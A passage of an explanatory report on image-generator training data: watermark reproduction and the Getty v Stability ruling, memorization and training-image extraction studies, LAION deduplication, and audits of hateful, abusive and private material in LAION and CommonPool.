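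Watermarks may have persisted in the Stable Diffusion 1.x series partly because version 1.2 continued training from version 1.1, which had already learned from unfiltered data. Further training on cleaner pictures weakens earlier associations but doesn't necessarily erase them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch and it still reproduced Getty's watermark.

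The filter also lets some watermarked pictures through. A picture with an estimated probability of 0.4 stays in the dataset, and if the estimates are accurate, four in ten such pictures have a watermark. Brox couldn't say whether the threshold was strict or how many watermarked pictures were left after filtering. He was surprised that people can build such complicated models but not a filter that is always correct.

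Even a small failure rate leaves many pictures when the starting number is this large. If all 12.3 million Getty items had gone through a filter that caught 95% of them, 615,000 would have remained. A filter that caught 99.9% would still have left 12,300, four times the upper end of the range that Carlini and colleagues found for whole pictures. That range may not apply to watermarks, but with so many pictures left, a good filter can reduce the marks without removing them. Developers can lower the threshold to catch more, but they will also discard more clean pictures that merely look like stock photographs.

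The tests found no iStock watermarks in images from the 2.x versions, although prompting with "vector art" had produced them in versions 1.2 to 1.4. The difference could come from a filter that caught iStock's watermark more reliably than Getty's, or from the training images, since the two series were trained on different subsets of LAION-5B.

### Cleaning the data before SDXL

During SDXL's development, Stability's staff treated watermarks as a reason to hold back the release. On 4 March 2023 they discussed a generated picture of a steampunk-style musician with a Getty watermark. One of them thought it was a fluke, since the team had already removed Getty's pictures, and suspected that the mark came from copies people had posted on Pinterest. This is plausible, since Pinterest is one of LAION-5B's large sources and a filter based on web addresses would miss Getty photographs posted there.

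The staff member suggested going back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and resuming training on a "Dewatermarked LAION". Continuing from the latest checkpoint with cleaner data would have taken less compute, so the suggestion makes sense if learned watermarks are hard to train away. That would also help explain why versions 1.2 to 1.4 kept producing them.

Six days later the team compared two builds. The alpha version drew a watermark every other time, while a colleague had yet to see one from the beta. Another engineer wrote the same day that he was constantly getting watermarks, along with furniture nobody had asked for. Others connected the furniture to what they called the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or added function for suppressing marks. If it was a filter, it may have changed the mix of subjects in the training data, since dropping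 stock photographs raises the share of everything else, including shops' product pictures. That is only a guess, but removing pictures for one fault generally changes how often the model sees each subject.

The cleaning seems to have worked. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit and found no watermarked images from the released SDXL or from version 1.6. Getty argued that this proved little, because a user who gets a watermarked image discards it and tries again. The judge agreed that people usually do that, but she found it striking that users had complained on Reddit about the earlier versions and not the later ones. She inferred that the filters kept watermarks out except when someone used a contrived prompt.

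The silence is convincing evidence of a large drop, but it can't distinguish a very low rate from zero. The pictures of Donald Glover and the Gabba prove that both models could still draw Getty's mark. Brox thought the models had been trained on few marked pictures, either because of a better filter or because Stability had found another way to remove Getty's pictures.

Cleaning the training data for a new model doesn't change models that have already been released. A model adapted from Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, starts with whatever 1.4 learned about watermarks. People had downloaded the open version of Stable Diffusion more than 200,000 times by October 2022, and users had uploaded as many as tens of thousands of models based on it, according to an estimate in an online article from December 2023.

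### Conditioning and masking

Filtering wastes data when half of the pictures are marked. Developers can instead keep the marked pictures and give the network a watermark score $m$ along with the caption $c$ during training, a method called conditioning. The network then learns the distribution $p(x \mid c, m)$ rather than $p(x \mid c)$. To generate a picture, the program sets $m$ to the value for "no watermark".

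How well conditioning on watermark scores works depends on the detector that supplies them. If half of the pictures are watermarked and the detector is right about 95% of both the marked and the clean ones, then 5% of the pictures it labels clean are marked. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would draw a watermark on about 5% of its pictures when asked for a clean one, compared with 50% without labels. Filtering with the same detector would also leave a training set in which 5% of the pictures are marked, but it would discard half of the original pictures. With conditioning, the network learns from all of them what the stadiums and faces under the banners look like.

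Conditioning also avoids the problem with negative prompts, because the score records the mark directly, whereas the word "watermark" seldom appears in the captions of marked pictures. In the guidance formula, a developer could replace the blank caption with the "watermarked" setting, and sampling would then steer away from the mark. The weakness is that a single network has to learn both settings. If it learns the difference poorly for some subjects, marks will appear in pictures that should be clean.

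Stability's messages offer little evidence of how well watermark conditioning works in practice. The researcher who wrote that half of the data had marks was describing a model trained without it. His remark shows that Stability's staff knew about the method by early 2023, but it includes no results from a model trained that way.

Masking works on regions of a picture rather than on whole pictures. A detector first marks out the area that the watermark covers, and the training loss then leaves this area out. If $i$ runs over the positions in the picture, the loss becomes

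$$\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta,i}(z,c)-\epsilon_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is 0 inside the marked area and 1 everywhere else. The network can estimate anything at all under the banner without raising the loss, so training never pushes it to draw one. It learns what belongs in that part of a picture from other, unmarked pictures. If a banner covers a tenth of a photograph, the remaining nine tenths still contribute to training. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described masking of defective regions in its 2025 report on the image generator Seedream 3.0.

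Masking needs a more precise detector than filtering does, because the detector has to find the whole mark. If it outlines Getty's logo but misses the photographer's name underneath, the model can still learn to put names on pictures. Masking also doesn't help when a mark is repeated all over a picture, since hardly anything would remain to train on. Such pictures are better left out, so masking supplements filtering more than it replaces it.

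Video generators also reproduce watermarks. In 2023, a text-to-video model from Alibaba's ModelScope platform often put the watermark of the stock agency Shutterstock on its clips. Its training data included WebVid, a collection of captioned preview clips from Shutterstock's website. Models can learn to reproduce subtitles in the same way, because subtitles appear in a similar place in many clips and the clips' descriptions rarely mention them.

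### What the court decided

The judge found that Stability had infringed trade marks in two respects, but called the findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". iStock's mark had appeared on pictures from the 1.x versions, though Stability was responsible only when people used those versions through its own online services. Getty's mark had appeared on pictures from the 2.x versions. The judge based these findings on a few pictures, including one of the Japanese temple gardens, and could not tell how many similar ones existed. The trade mark claims about SDXL and version 1.6 failed.

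Getty had already dropped its claim that training the model infringed copyright, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, which Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model doesn't store or reproduce the photographs. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reports that Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, with Getty asking it to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement. The appeal does not cover the trade mark findings about generated watermarks.

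## Repeated pairs and copied training images

Image generators can learn to reproduce whole training pictures as well as watermarks. Researchers call the copying of whole pictures memorization, and it is most likely when a picture appears repeatedly with the same caption.

### Why the same pair turns up again

Shops that sell the same product often use the manufacturer's photograph and product name. Print-on-demand sites use software to paste each new design onto a ready-made photograph of a T-shirt or mug, and other shops then republish the image. On Pinterest, users save copies of pictures they like. According to *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022), about 5.4 billion of 8 billion Pinterest images, or 64%, were near-duplicates, in groups that averaged six images. Among images created on the site, the share of near-duplicates rose from 46.7% in 2014 to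 60.8% in 2019.

LAION checked for duplicates by comparing web addresses and alt texts, so it counted the same photograph on two shops' servers as two pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a similar check for CommonPool, which probably has the same weakness.

Captions repeat even more than pictures do. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 1.25 billion of LAION-2B-en's captions, more than half, exactly match at least one other. The most common, "Front Cover", occurs about a million times. A repeated caption doesn't by itself create a risk of copying, because a caption like "Front Cover" presumably goes with many different books and doesn't lead to any one of them. Removing duplicate pictures leaves many repeated captions in place. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that 5.21% of pairs shared a caption in a collection of Wikipedia pictures with no duplicates,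 and "coat of arms" was the most frequent.

### Counting the duplicates in LAION-2B-en

Comparing files byte by byte finds only identical copies, so it misses a photograph that a shop has shrunk. A perceptual hash, a short code for a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark, matches copies that have been resized or compressed, but not ones that have been cropped or flipped. Neural network vectors find more copies, but comparing two billion vectors with one another takes enormous computing power.

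Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, made the search for duplicates practical by starting from the CLIP vectors that LAION had already published. They trained a small network to shorten the vectors while keeping similar pictures close together, rounded each shortened vector to a combination of entries from a fixed list, and searched for neighbours only in the nearest of 65,536 groups.

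Rounding makes an ordinary distance cut-off unreliable. If $q(y)$ is the rounded version of vector $y$, the search measures $d(x,y) = \lVert x - q(y)\rVert$, which isn't zero even when a picture meets itself. But a true copy rounds to the same value as the original, so its distance should equal $d(x,x)$. The team therefore flagged $y$ as a duplicate of $x$ if

$$\frac{|d(x,x) - d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)} < 0.01$$

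The three versions of the search found between 625 and 682 million duplicates, and checking a sample against the original CLIP vectors confirmed 91% to 92% of them. The team rounds the total to about 700 million, or roughly 30% of LAION-2B-en. The true total could be higher or lower, since about a tenth of the flagged images may be false positives and the search also misses some duplicates. Webster (2023) notes in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that around 500 million of the duplicates are identical files, which is a firmer lower figure.

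### Recovering training pictures from a generator

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces pictures from its training data. The experts in the Getty case cited this study under the name of its co-author Carlini. The researchers expected the model to be most likely to reproduce repeated pictures. They compared the CLIP vectors of its 160 million training pictures, chose the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates and used their captions as prompts. They generated 500 pictures per caption, 175 million in total.

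A generator normally produces a different picture each time, so the team suspected a copy if at least ten of the 500 pictures generated from a caption were nearly identical to one another. Plain grey backgrounds made unrelated pictures look alike, so the team cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged how similar two pictures were by their least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

They then measured the distance between each suspected copy and the training picture:

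$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the pixel values, scaled so that the distance runs from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of pixel values. A distance of 0.15 or less counted as a copy. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. By this measure, 94 pictures were copies, and inspection by eye added 13 more. The reported total is 109, although the two numbers add up to 107. Either way, about one caption in 3,200 yielded a copy. Of the copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

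Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, or only about one training example in a million. Because the study had chosen highly repeated pictures, it could hardly have found much copying of rarer ones. The team therefore also tried 10,000 pictures that were unlike anything else in Stable Diffusion's training data, and recovered none. Google's Imagen reproduced three of 500 such pictures, each of which occurred only once in its training data, and 23 of its 1,000 most repeated pictures. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to Imagen's greater size and its longer training on fewer pictures. Repetition makes copying much more likely, but a large enough model can also copy pictures that appear only once.

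Diffusion models copy repeated pairs because they learn $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of images given a caption. If a caption occurs a thousand times, always with the same photograph, that photograph gets all the probability, and a model that has learned the distribution perfectly can generate nothing else for that caption. A caption that occurs only once also has just one image, but the network sees the pair too rarely to fit it and relies on what it has learned from similar captions. In an experiment on small images, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a single model memorized the duplicated part of its training set and still generated new images from the rest.

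### How a caption becomes a key

If captions matter as much as this argument implies, it should be harder to get a model to reproduce a picture that is repeated under many different captions. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, first tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a subset of eight million LAION pairs, they found about 50 groups with at least 250 near-identical pictures each, and used 40 captions from each group as prompts. The model closely reproduced pictures only from some groups whose captions were also alike.

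They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on small sets of pictures under controlled conditions. To measure copying, they used SSCD, a network built to recognise copies, even edited ones. They scored each generated picture by its similarity to the closest training picture and reported the 95th percentile of these scores. A score above 0.5 usually means the picture copies at least an object.

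One experiment compared four kinds of caption on photographs of ten kinds of object. Copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image", and highest when the captioning model BLIP had described each picture individually. Captions made of six random tokens led to less copying than BLIP's, even though each was unique. A model seems most likely to copy a training image when the image's caption is both distinctive and related to what the image shows.

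An experiment with 10,000 LAION image-caption pairs also varied how often pictures were repeated. In the sets with repetition, duplicated pictures were five times as likely to come up in training as the others.

| Training pictures | Captions as described | Every picture has about 20 captions |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Repeated, with a different caption each time | 0.576 | 0.470 |
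| Repeated, always with the same caption | 0.663 | 0.470 |

The last two rows of the right-hand column describe the same set-up, so they have the same score. Varying the captions of repeated pictures brought copying below the level for no repeats. The score without repeats is probably so high because the training run was long. At 100,000 steps of 16 pictures, the model saw each of the 10,000 pairs about 160 times. These scores therefore overstate how much a model that saw each of billions of pairs once would copy, but the comparison between captions should still hold. Replacing or adding random words in the prompts also reduced copying, lowering the score of the model in the last row from 0.663 to 0.555.

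*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) traces part of this effect to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP to turn each prompt into 77 vectors. CLIP's training shapes only the vector for the end-of-text marker, which has to summarise the whole caption. The software fills unused positions with the same marker, so a short caption reaches the generator with dozens of near-copies of its summary. Kim and No studied 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image. Blanking the vectors for the words left most of the output recognisable, but keeping only those vectors ruined it.

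### One template for many products

Shops also publish many nearly identical pictures. A flooring catalogue may show one furnished room dozens of times, changing only the carpet, with captions that follow one pattern. Webster found that prompts from a Shaw Floors series made generators reproduce the room, and that one prompt could reproduce several different rooms from the series.

Webster called these outputs template copies. The training images that cause them are hard to remove, because a program detects those images as close duplicates only if it ignores the part that varies.

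| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

Webster tested DeepFloyd and Midjourney with prompts selected using Stable Diffusion 1, and tried only about 100 on Midjourney, so the counts can't be used to rank the models. In these counts, exact copies were rarer than template copies where developers had removed duplicates.

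People can get a template copy without using a training caption as the prompt. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, such as "unisex t-shirts", and added a word or two such as "Galaxy" or "Floral". They identified 67 templates, from 43 of the phrases, in 11,400 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person, presumably someone who had modelled for a shop.

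### Copying after deduplication

Removing duplicates reduces copying but doesn't end it. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures, and retrained an image model that doesn't use captions. It reproduced 986 training pictures in about a million attempts, compared with 1,280 before.

The effect on large generators is harder to isolate, because Stable Diffusion 2 changed both the text encoder and the training data. Kim and No argue that the new encoder, which no longer fills the empty positions with end-of-text markers, explains much of the drop in exact copies. A test in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), suggests that the data matter too. The team trained two small models of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 design, one on data without exact duplicates and the other on data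 without near-duplicates either. Removing the near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth, and the encoder can't account for that difference because both models had the same design.

Developers now usually combine several checks for duplicates. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open set of about 104 million image-text pairs. Comparing web addresses and perceptual hashes removed some 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources and 1.9 million between them. SSCD then found another 5.2 million that the hashes had missed, including crops, flips and watermarked copies. To preserve variety, the team kept both images when their SSCD similarity was below 0.75. Catalogue pictures that share a template but differ over a large area could fall below that threshold, so some templates may remain.

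Newer generators have copied less in the tests so far. Yarkoni and colleagues tried their phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX schnell and Midjourney 6.1, and found weaker traces, such as a person in a familiar pose on a changed background. But they had chosen those phrases for their effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a search designed for the newer models might find more. Kim and No note that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

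Some recent generators, called autoregressive models, may copy more. They build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues recovered 698 training pictures from one such model, VAR-d30, with only 5,000 attempts. They gave the model the beginning of each picture to complete, which is far more help than a caption. The model had also learned from ImageNet's class labels, so the result is weak evidence about web captions.

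### What counts as a copy, and how often users get one

Nasr and colleagues chose a strict definition of memorisation. Their prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a recognisable picture of Obama, but it didn't count as memorised because no training picture was within a distance of 0.3. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar definition and notes that it doesn't fully capture copyright infringement or harm to privacy. Yarkoni and colleagues also found a picture that combined one person's tattoo with another's hair. A strict test can miss this kind of copying, although people recognise both sources. They showed 70 volunteers generated pictures beside the suspected originals, and the volunteers' judgements largely agreed with the researchers' own. Looser measures can produce false matches. For example, SSCD sometimes gives high scores to pictures that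 share only a plain texture or a style.

The choice of prompts affects the result just as much. Training captions are the most effective prompts for reproducing training images, so tests that use them show what a model can reproduce rather than what its users usually get. Somepalli and colleagues instead ran 100,000 random prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, the collection of real users' prompts that Stability later used in the Getty case. About 1,200 of the resulting pictures (1.2%) had a similarity score above 0.5 when compared with some 400 million training pictures. The true rate could be lower because some matches were false, or higher because the search covered only about 40% of the training data.

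Yarkoni and colleagues searched 1.8 million DiffusionDB prompts for their product phrases and found 818 matches. They tested 15 short ones, and seven produced a template copy. If all 818 behaved the same way, about one in 4,700 DiffusionDB prompts could produce a copy. This estimate is probably too high for these phrases, because short prompts have fewer other words that could change the picture, but it omits any templates that their 108 phrases didn't reach.

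## Hateful, sexual and private material in the datasets

More than half of the training pictures that researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion show a recognisable person. The harm such copying can do depends on what the training data contains, so auditors have searched LAION and CommonPool for hateful, sexual and private material. They began by typing ordinary words into a search page. Later they ran a classifier over millions of captions, compared images with lists of known illegal ones, and read CVs they found in the data.

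### Searching LAION-400M

LAION published LAION-400M with a search page that returned the pictures whose CLIP vectors were closest to the vector for the word a user typed. Users soon complained that harmless searches brought up pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested the page in September 2021. Searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Latina" returned pictures from pornographic sites, as did "Aunty", "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and even "big" and "small". Some of the pictures showed rape, and others were doctored images of famous women.

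A search page shows only the closest matches, so a few hundred bad pictures out of 400 million can fill the screen. CLIP might also have linked the words to pornography regardless of the captions. To check whether the problem lay in the data, the team searched the captions for three of the words and counted how many of the matching pairs had a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or the web address.

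| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with a listed term | Of these, pairs that LAION tagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

LAION had estimated that under 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe, so these shares are strikingly high. They are also rough, because the word list includes "hot", which also describes weather and food. If the search matched parts of words, it also counted every web address containing "photo". Birhane and colleagues took the last column as a sign that LAION's tag was unreliable. Some of the gap probably comes from their own broad list, but the counts can't show how much.

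They also found ordinary pictures with accurate captions followed by strings of obscene words. An image classifier would pass these pairs because the pictures are harmless.

### Why CLIP can prefer an abusive caption

LAION relied on CLIP scores to filter out bad image-caption pairs, but these scores don't measure whether a caption is fair or true. Birhane and colleagues scored two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so the filter would have kept the demeaning caption and discarded the accurate one. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a caption calling him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above the threshold, while one calling him a former president scored below it.

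This can happen because CLIP favours text that distinguishes a picture from others. The false story about Kenya mostly accompanied pictures of Obama, so it could identify him better than the accurate phrase "former president", which fits several men.

The Collins example is weaker evidence of prejudice because the two captions differ in more than the insult. The demeaning one also mentions her smile and her orange suit, both visible in the portrait, and those details may have raised its CLIP score. A fairer test would have compared "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit" with "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit". The team presented the two portraits as easily constructed examples and did not count how often the filter had produced such a result in LAION-400M.

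The auditors also reported nausea and headaches from looking through the pictures by hand, and they worked away from their offices so that colleagues wouldn't see the screen. LAION, by contrast, estimated that it could add at least another billion image-text pairs for every $5,000 in donations.

### Measuring hate in captions

A program can read far more captions than a person can. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran an open-source classifier called pysentimiento on random samples of LAION's captions. The paper is a later version of the dataset half of *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, which had criticised the idea that scale beats noise. For each caption the classifier estimates three probabilities: that the text is hateful, that it targets a specific person or group, and that it is aggressive. The team defined the Hate Content Rate as the percentage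 of captions with a probability above a threshold $P$:

$$\text{HCR}(P) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(p_i > P)$$

Here $N$ is the number of captions, $p_i$ is the probability for caption $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a combined rate, $p_i$ is the largest of the three probabilities. LAION stores LAION-400M in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128, and the team drew 100,000 captions from each file.

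| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Captions this implies in the whole dataset | about 1.2 million | about 8 million |

The headline rise of nearly 12% in the rate of flagged captions is relative. The lower end of the interval for LAION-2B-en is 12.26% higher than the upper end for LAION-400M. This comparison is deliberately cautious, since the two central estimates differ by 15%. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or about one extra flagged caption in 2,200. LAION-2B-en also had the higher rate at all the other thresholds.

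Sampling error can't explain the difference, and dataset size may not either, since a random fifth of LAION-2B-en would be about as large as LAION-400M and would still have a rate of about 0.344%. Something about how LAION collected the extra pairs must have changed. The team suggests that the crawl reached worse parts of the web, or that lowering the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 let in more hateful captions. Two datasets are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

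### What the classifier gets wrong

The absolute rates depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. Birhane and colleagues print several captions with their scores. A political headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants got a hateful probability of 0.902, nearly as high as the descriptions of violent pornography in the same list. Some readers would call it hostile to immigrants and others an ordinary partisan claim. A joke asking someone to burn a man's trousers got an aggressive probability of 0.517, and a slogan on a long-sleeved T-shirt got 0.559 for targeting someone. Both would count towards the combined rate at a threshold of 0.5.

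Those two captions had hateful probabilities of about 0.4, so they would count towards the combined rate but not the hateful rate. The combined rate should therefore be higher, yet the paper gives the same figures for both rates, 0.298% and 0.344%. Either way, the rates are well under 1%.

When hateful captions are this rare, a small error rate has a large effect. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those mistakes would make up a third of everything it flagged in LAION-400M. The team didn't check by hand what share of the flagged captions were hateful. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, provided the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. But if the later crawl took in more political news, some of the rise could come from headlines flagged by mistake.

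The classifier also misses phrases that are insulting only beside a particular photograph, because it checks captions without their pictures. The team knew of no research on how well it handles different varieties of English. Other researchers have found that hate-speech classifiers flag tweets in African-American English far more often than other tweets, so filtering captions with such a tool could remove harmless text by and about the people it should protect.

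LAION supplied its own safety score with each pair in LAION-2B-en, based on the picture alone and running from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), with a recommended cut-off of 0.5. The score was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. Pysentimiento scored about 6% of the captions above the cut-off as hateful, compared with 0.24% of those below it. However, far more pictures fall below the cut-off. If 3% of pictures score as unsafe, which is close to what LAION later found at a slightly lower cut-off, more than half of the hateful captions belong to pictures scored as safe. The team recommends checking pictures and captions together, and publishing the raw scores so that developers can filter more strictly for children's stories than for stock photographs.

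### Links to images of child sexual abuse

Most American researchers may not legally look at images of child sexual abuse, so studying them requires another method. People had suspected for some time that LAION-5B linked to such images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a LAION engineer wrote in 2021 that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and an engineer removed the entry seven months later.

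Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, confirmed the suspicion that LAION-5B linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), without viewing any of the images. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He sent web addresses from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The service accepted about five addresses a second, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken some 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the image-caption pairs that LAION's safety score rated most likely to be unsafe.

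He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, where staff who may legally view such material confirmed or rejected each one. He then used the CLIP vectors of the confirmed images to look for similar ones elsewhere in the dataset. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first part of LAION-5B's non-English section, and that a search around them turned up 2,773 more candidates. About 1,954 of those pictures were still online, and 88 of them matched known abuse images. A classifier built to recognise new abuse images supplied further candidates, and an American child-protection centre supplied exact file fingerprints to compare with the ones in LAION's metadata.

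Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. He told Hendrix that about 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked. Anyone who had trained a model earlier could therefore have downloaded pictures he could not test. His report calls the count a significant underestimate, and his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he found.

### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

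LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and had filtered the data before release. Thiel agreed that the team had tried, but thought its filter was poor. The filter used CLIP and a list of keywords to find unwanted concepts. One keyword was "underaged", a legal term that people who share such images don't use and that an image model hardly recognises. Thiel said that if LAION had consulted a child-protection organisation, it could have removed every known image while building the dataset.

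Deleting the links afterwards could expose them, because copies of the old list were already in circulation and anyone could compare one with a cleaned list to see which links were missing. Thiel concluded that LAION would have to change the dataset substantially instead of removing only a few thousand entries.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports that it obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse images and their web addresses from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and others from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints it had computed for LAION-5B's images in early 2023, so nobody at LAION had to open a link, and found 2,236 matches, about one pair in 2.6 million. It also removed pairs with very high safety scores and suspicious words in the caption, 65 million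 in all. This hides the 2,236 links from anyone comparing the two datasets, since only about one missing link in 29,000 is a match. A stricter version leaves out 176 million pairs, including most pornography.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The number is a good estimate of how many known abuse images LAION-5B contained as identical files. LAION had computed the fingerprints in early 2023, so links that died later didn't affect the count, and many of the 2,236 links may have stopped working before anyone checked them. But exact fingerprints miss resized or recompressed copies, which PhotoDNA would catch, and neither method can find abuse images that no organisation has listed. The number is therefore an upper bound only on exact matches to known images, not on all the abuse images in LAION-5B.

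Cleaning the list did not change the copies and models that people already had. Stanford had urged anyone with training sets made from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned (Fortune, 2023). According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce abuse images. Runway removed one such model, an early and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, around the time of the new release.

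### CVs, identity documents and faces

Much of what auditors found in CommonPool is private, though legal to view. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* audits the smallest edition, a random sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs, or 0.1% of the whole. When the team downloaded it in April 2025, 21.4% of the pictures were no longer available. They used one program to read the text in the remaining pictures and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag names and identity numbers. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the team checked the flagged pairs by hand and counted only what they could confirm.

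They found images of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, American driving licences, social security numbers, and passports from several countries. They give no total for these documents. They also found birth certificates, most of which belonged to celebrities, but some belonged to children. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

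Researchers searched a random 0.1% sample of CommonPool for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They accepted a CV as real only if an online profile or news story with the same name matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and year of graduation. They confirmed 168, which scales up to between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset, allowing for sampling error. The number of real CVs is probably higher, since many people have no public profile to match and the search used English words.

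Many of the 168 CVs gave a phone number, an email address or a home address, and some listed a disability, a criminal record check or the birth dates of the owner's children. Four in five came from Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare servers, which often hold copies, so a CV may still be available through the dataset after its owner takes it off their own page. Most of the CVs that the team could date went online before 2022, when hardly anyone could have expected them to be used to train an image generator.

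CommonPool's makers tried to hide faces. A detector marks them, and the download program blurs the marked areas unless the user switches this off. The audit team checked 100,000 pictures with a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, which found faces in 1,445 pictures where the first had found none. The team looked at these and saw real human faces in 854, drawings in 357, and no face in 234. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, that is an estimated 100 to 119 million pictures with unblurred faces. Most of the faces are smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to identify easily. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, which would make roughly 6.7 million such pictures in CommonPool.

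The image files also contain personal details. Cameras store settings, dates and sometimes coordinates in a photo's file, and CommonPool's download program extracts them. About 102,000 files in the sample had a location entry, and 28.6% of a random selection of these held exact coordinates. This suggests that about 29 million files in the whole dataset record exactly where the photo was taken.

Other captions reveal sensitive information. The team confirmed 142 pairs that connect a full name with a religion, a race or a sexual orientation. One names a high school student who had attended a queer event and given the photograph to a news site for an article. The student had agreed to its publication there, but not to its use as training data. Neither a hate classifier nor a list of illegal images would flag the pair, because it is accurate and the site published it with consent.

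### How the dataset makers reply

LAION and CommonPool's developers both say their datasets are for research, and LAION strongly advises against using Re-LAION-5B in industry. CommonPool's developers also warned that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". These warnings aren't binding, and the licences for both datasets allow commercial use. People had downloaded CommonPool and its related sets more than two million times by the time of the privacy audit, and Stability AI, a LAION-5B sponsor, used LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion.

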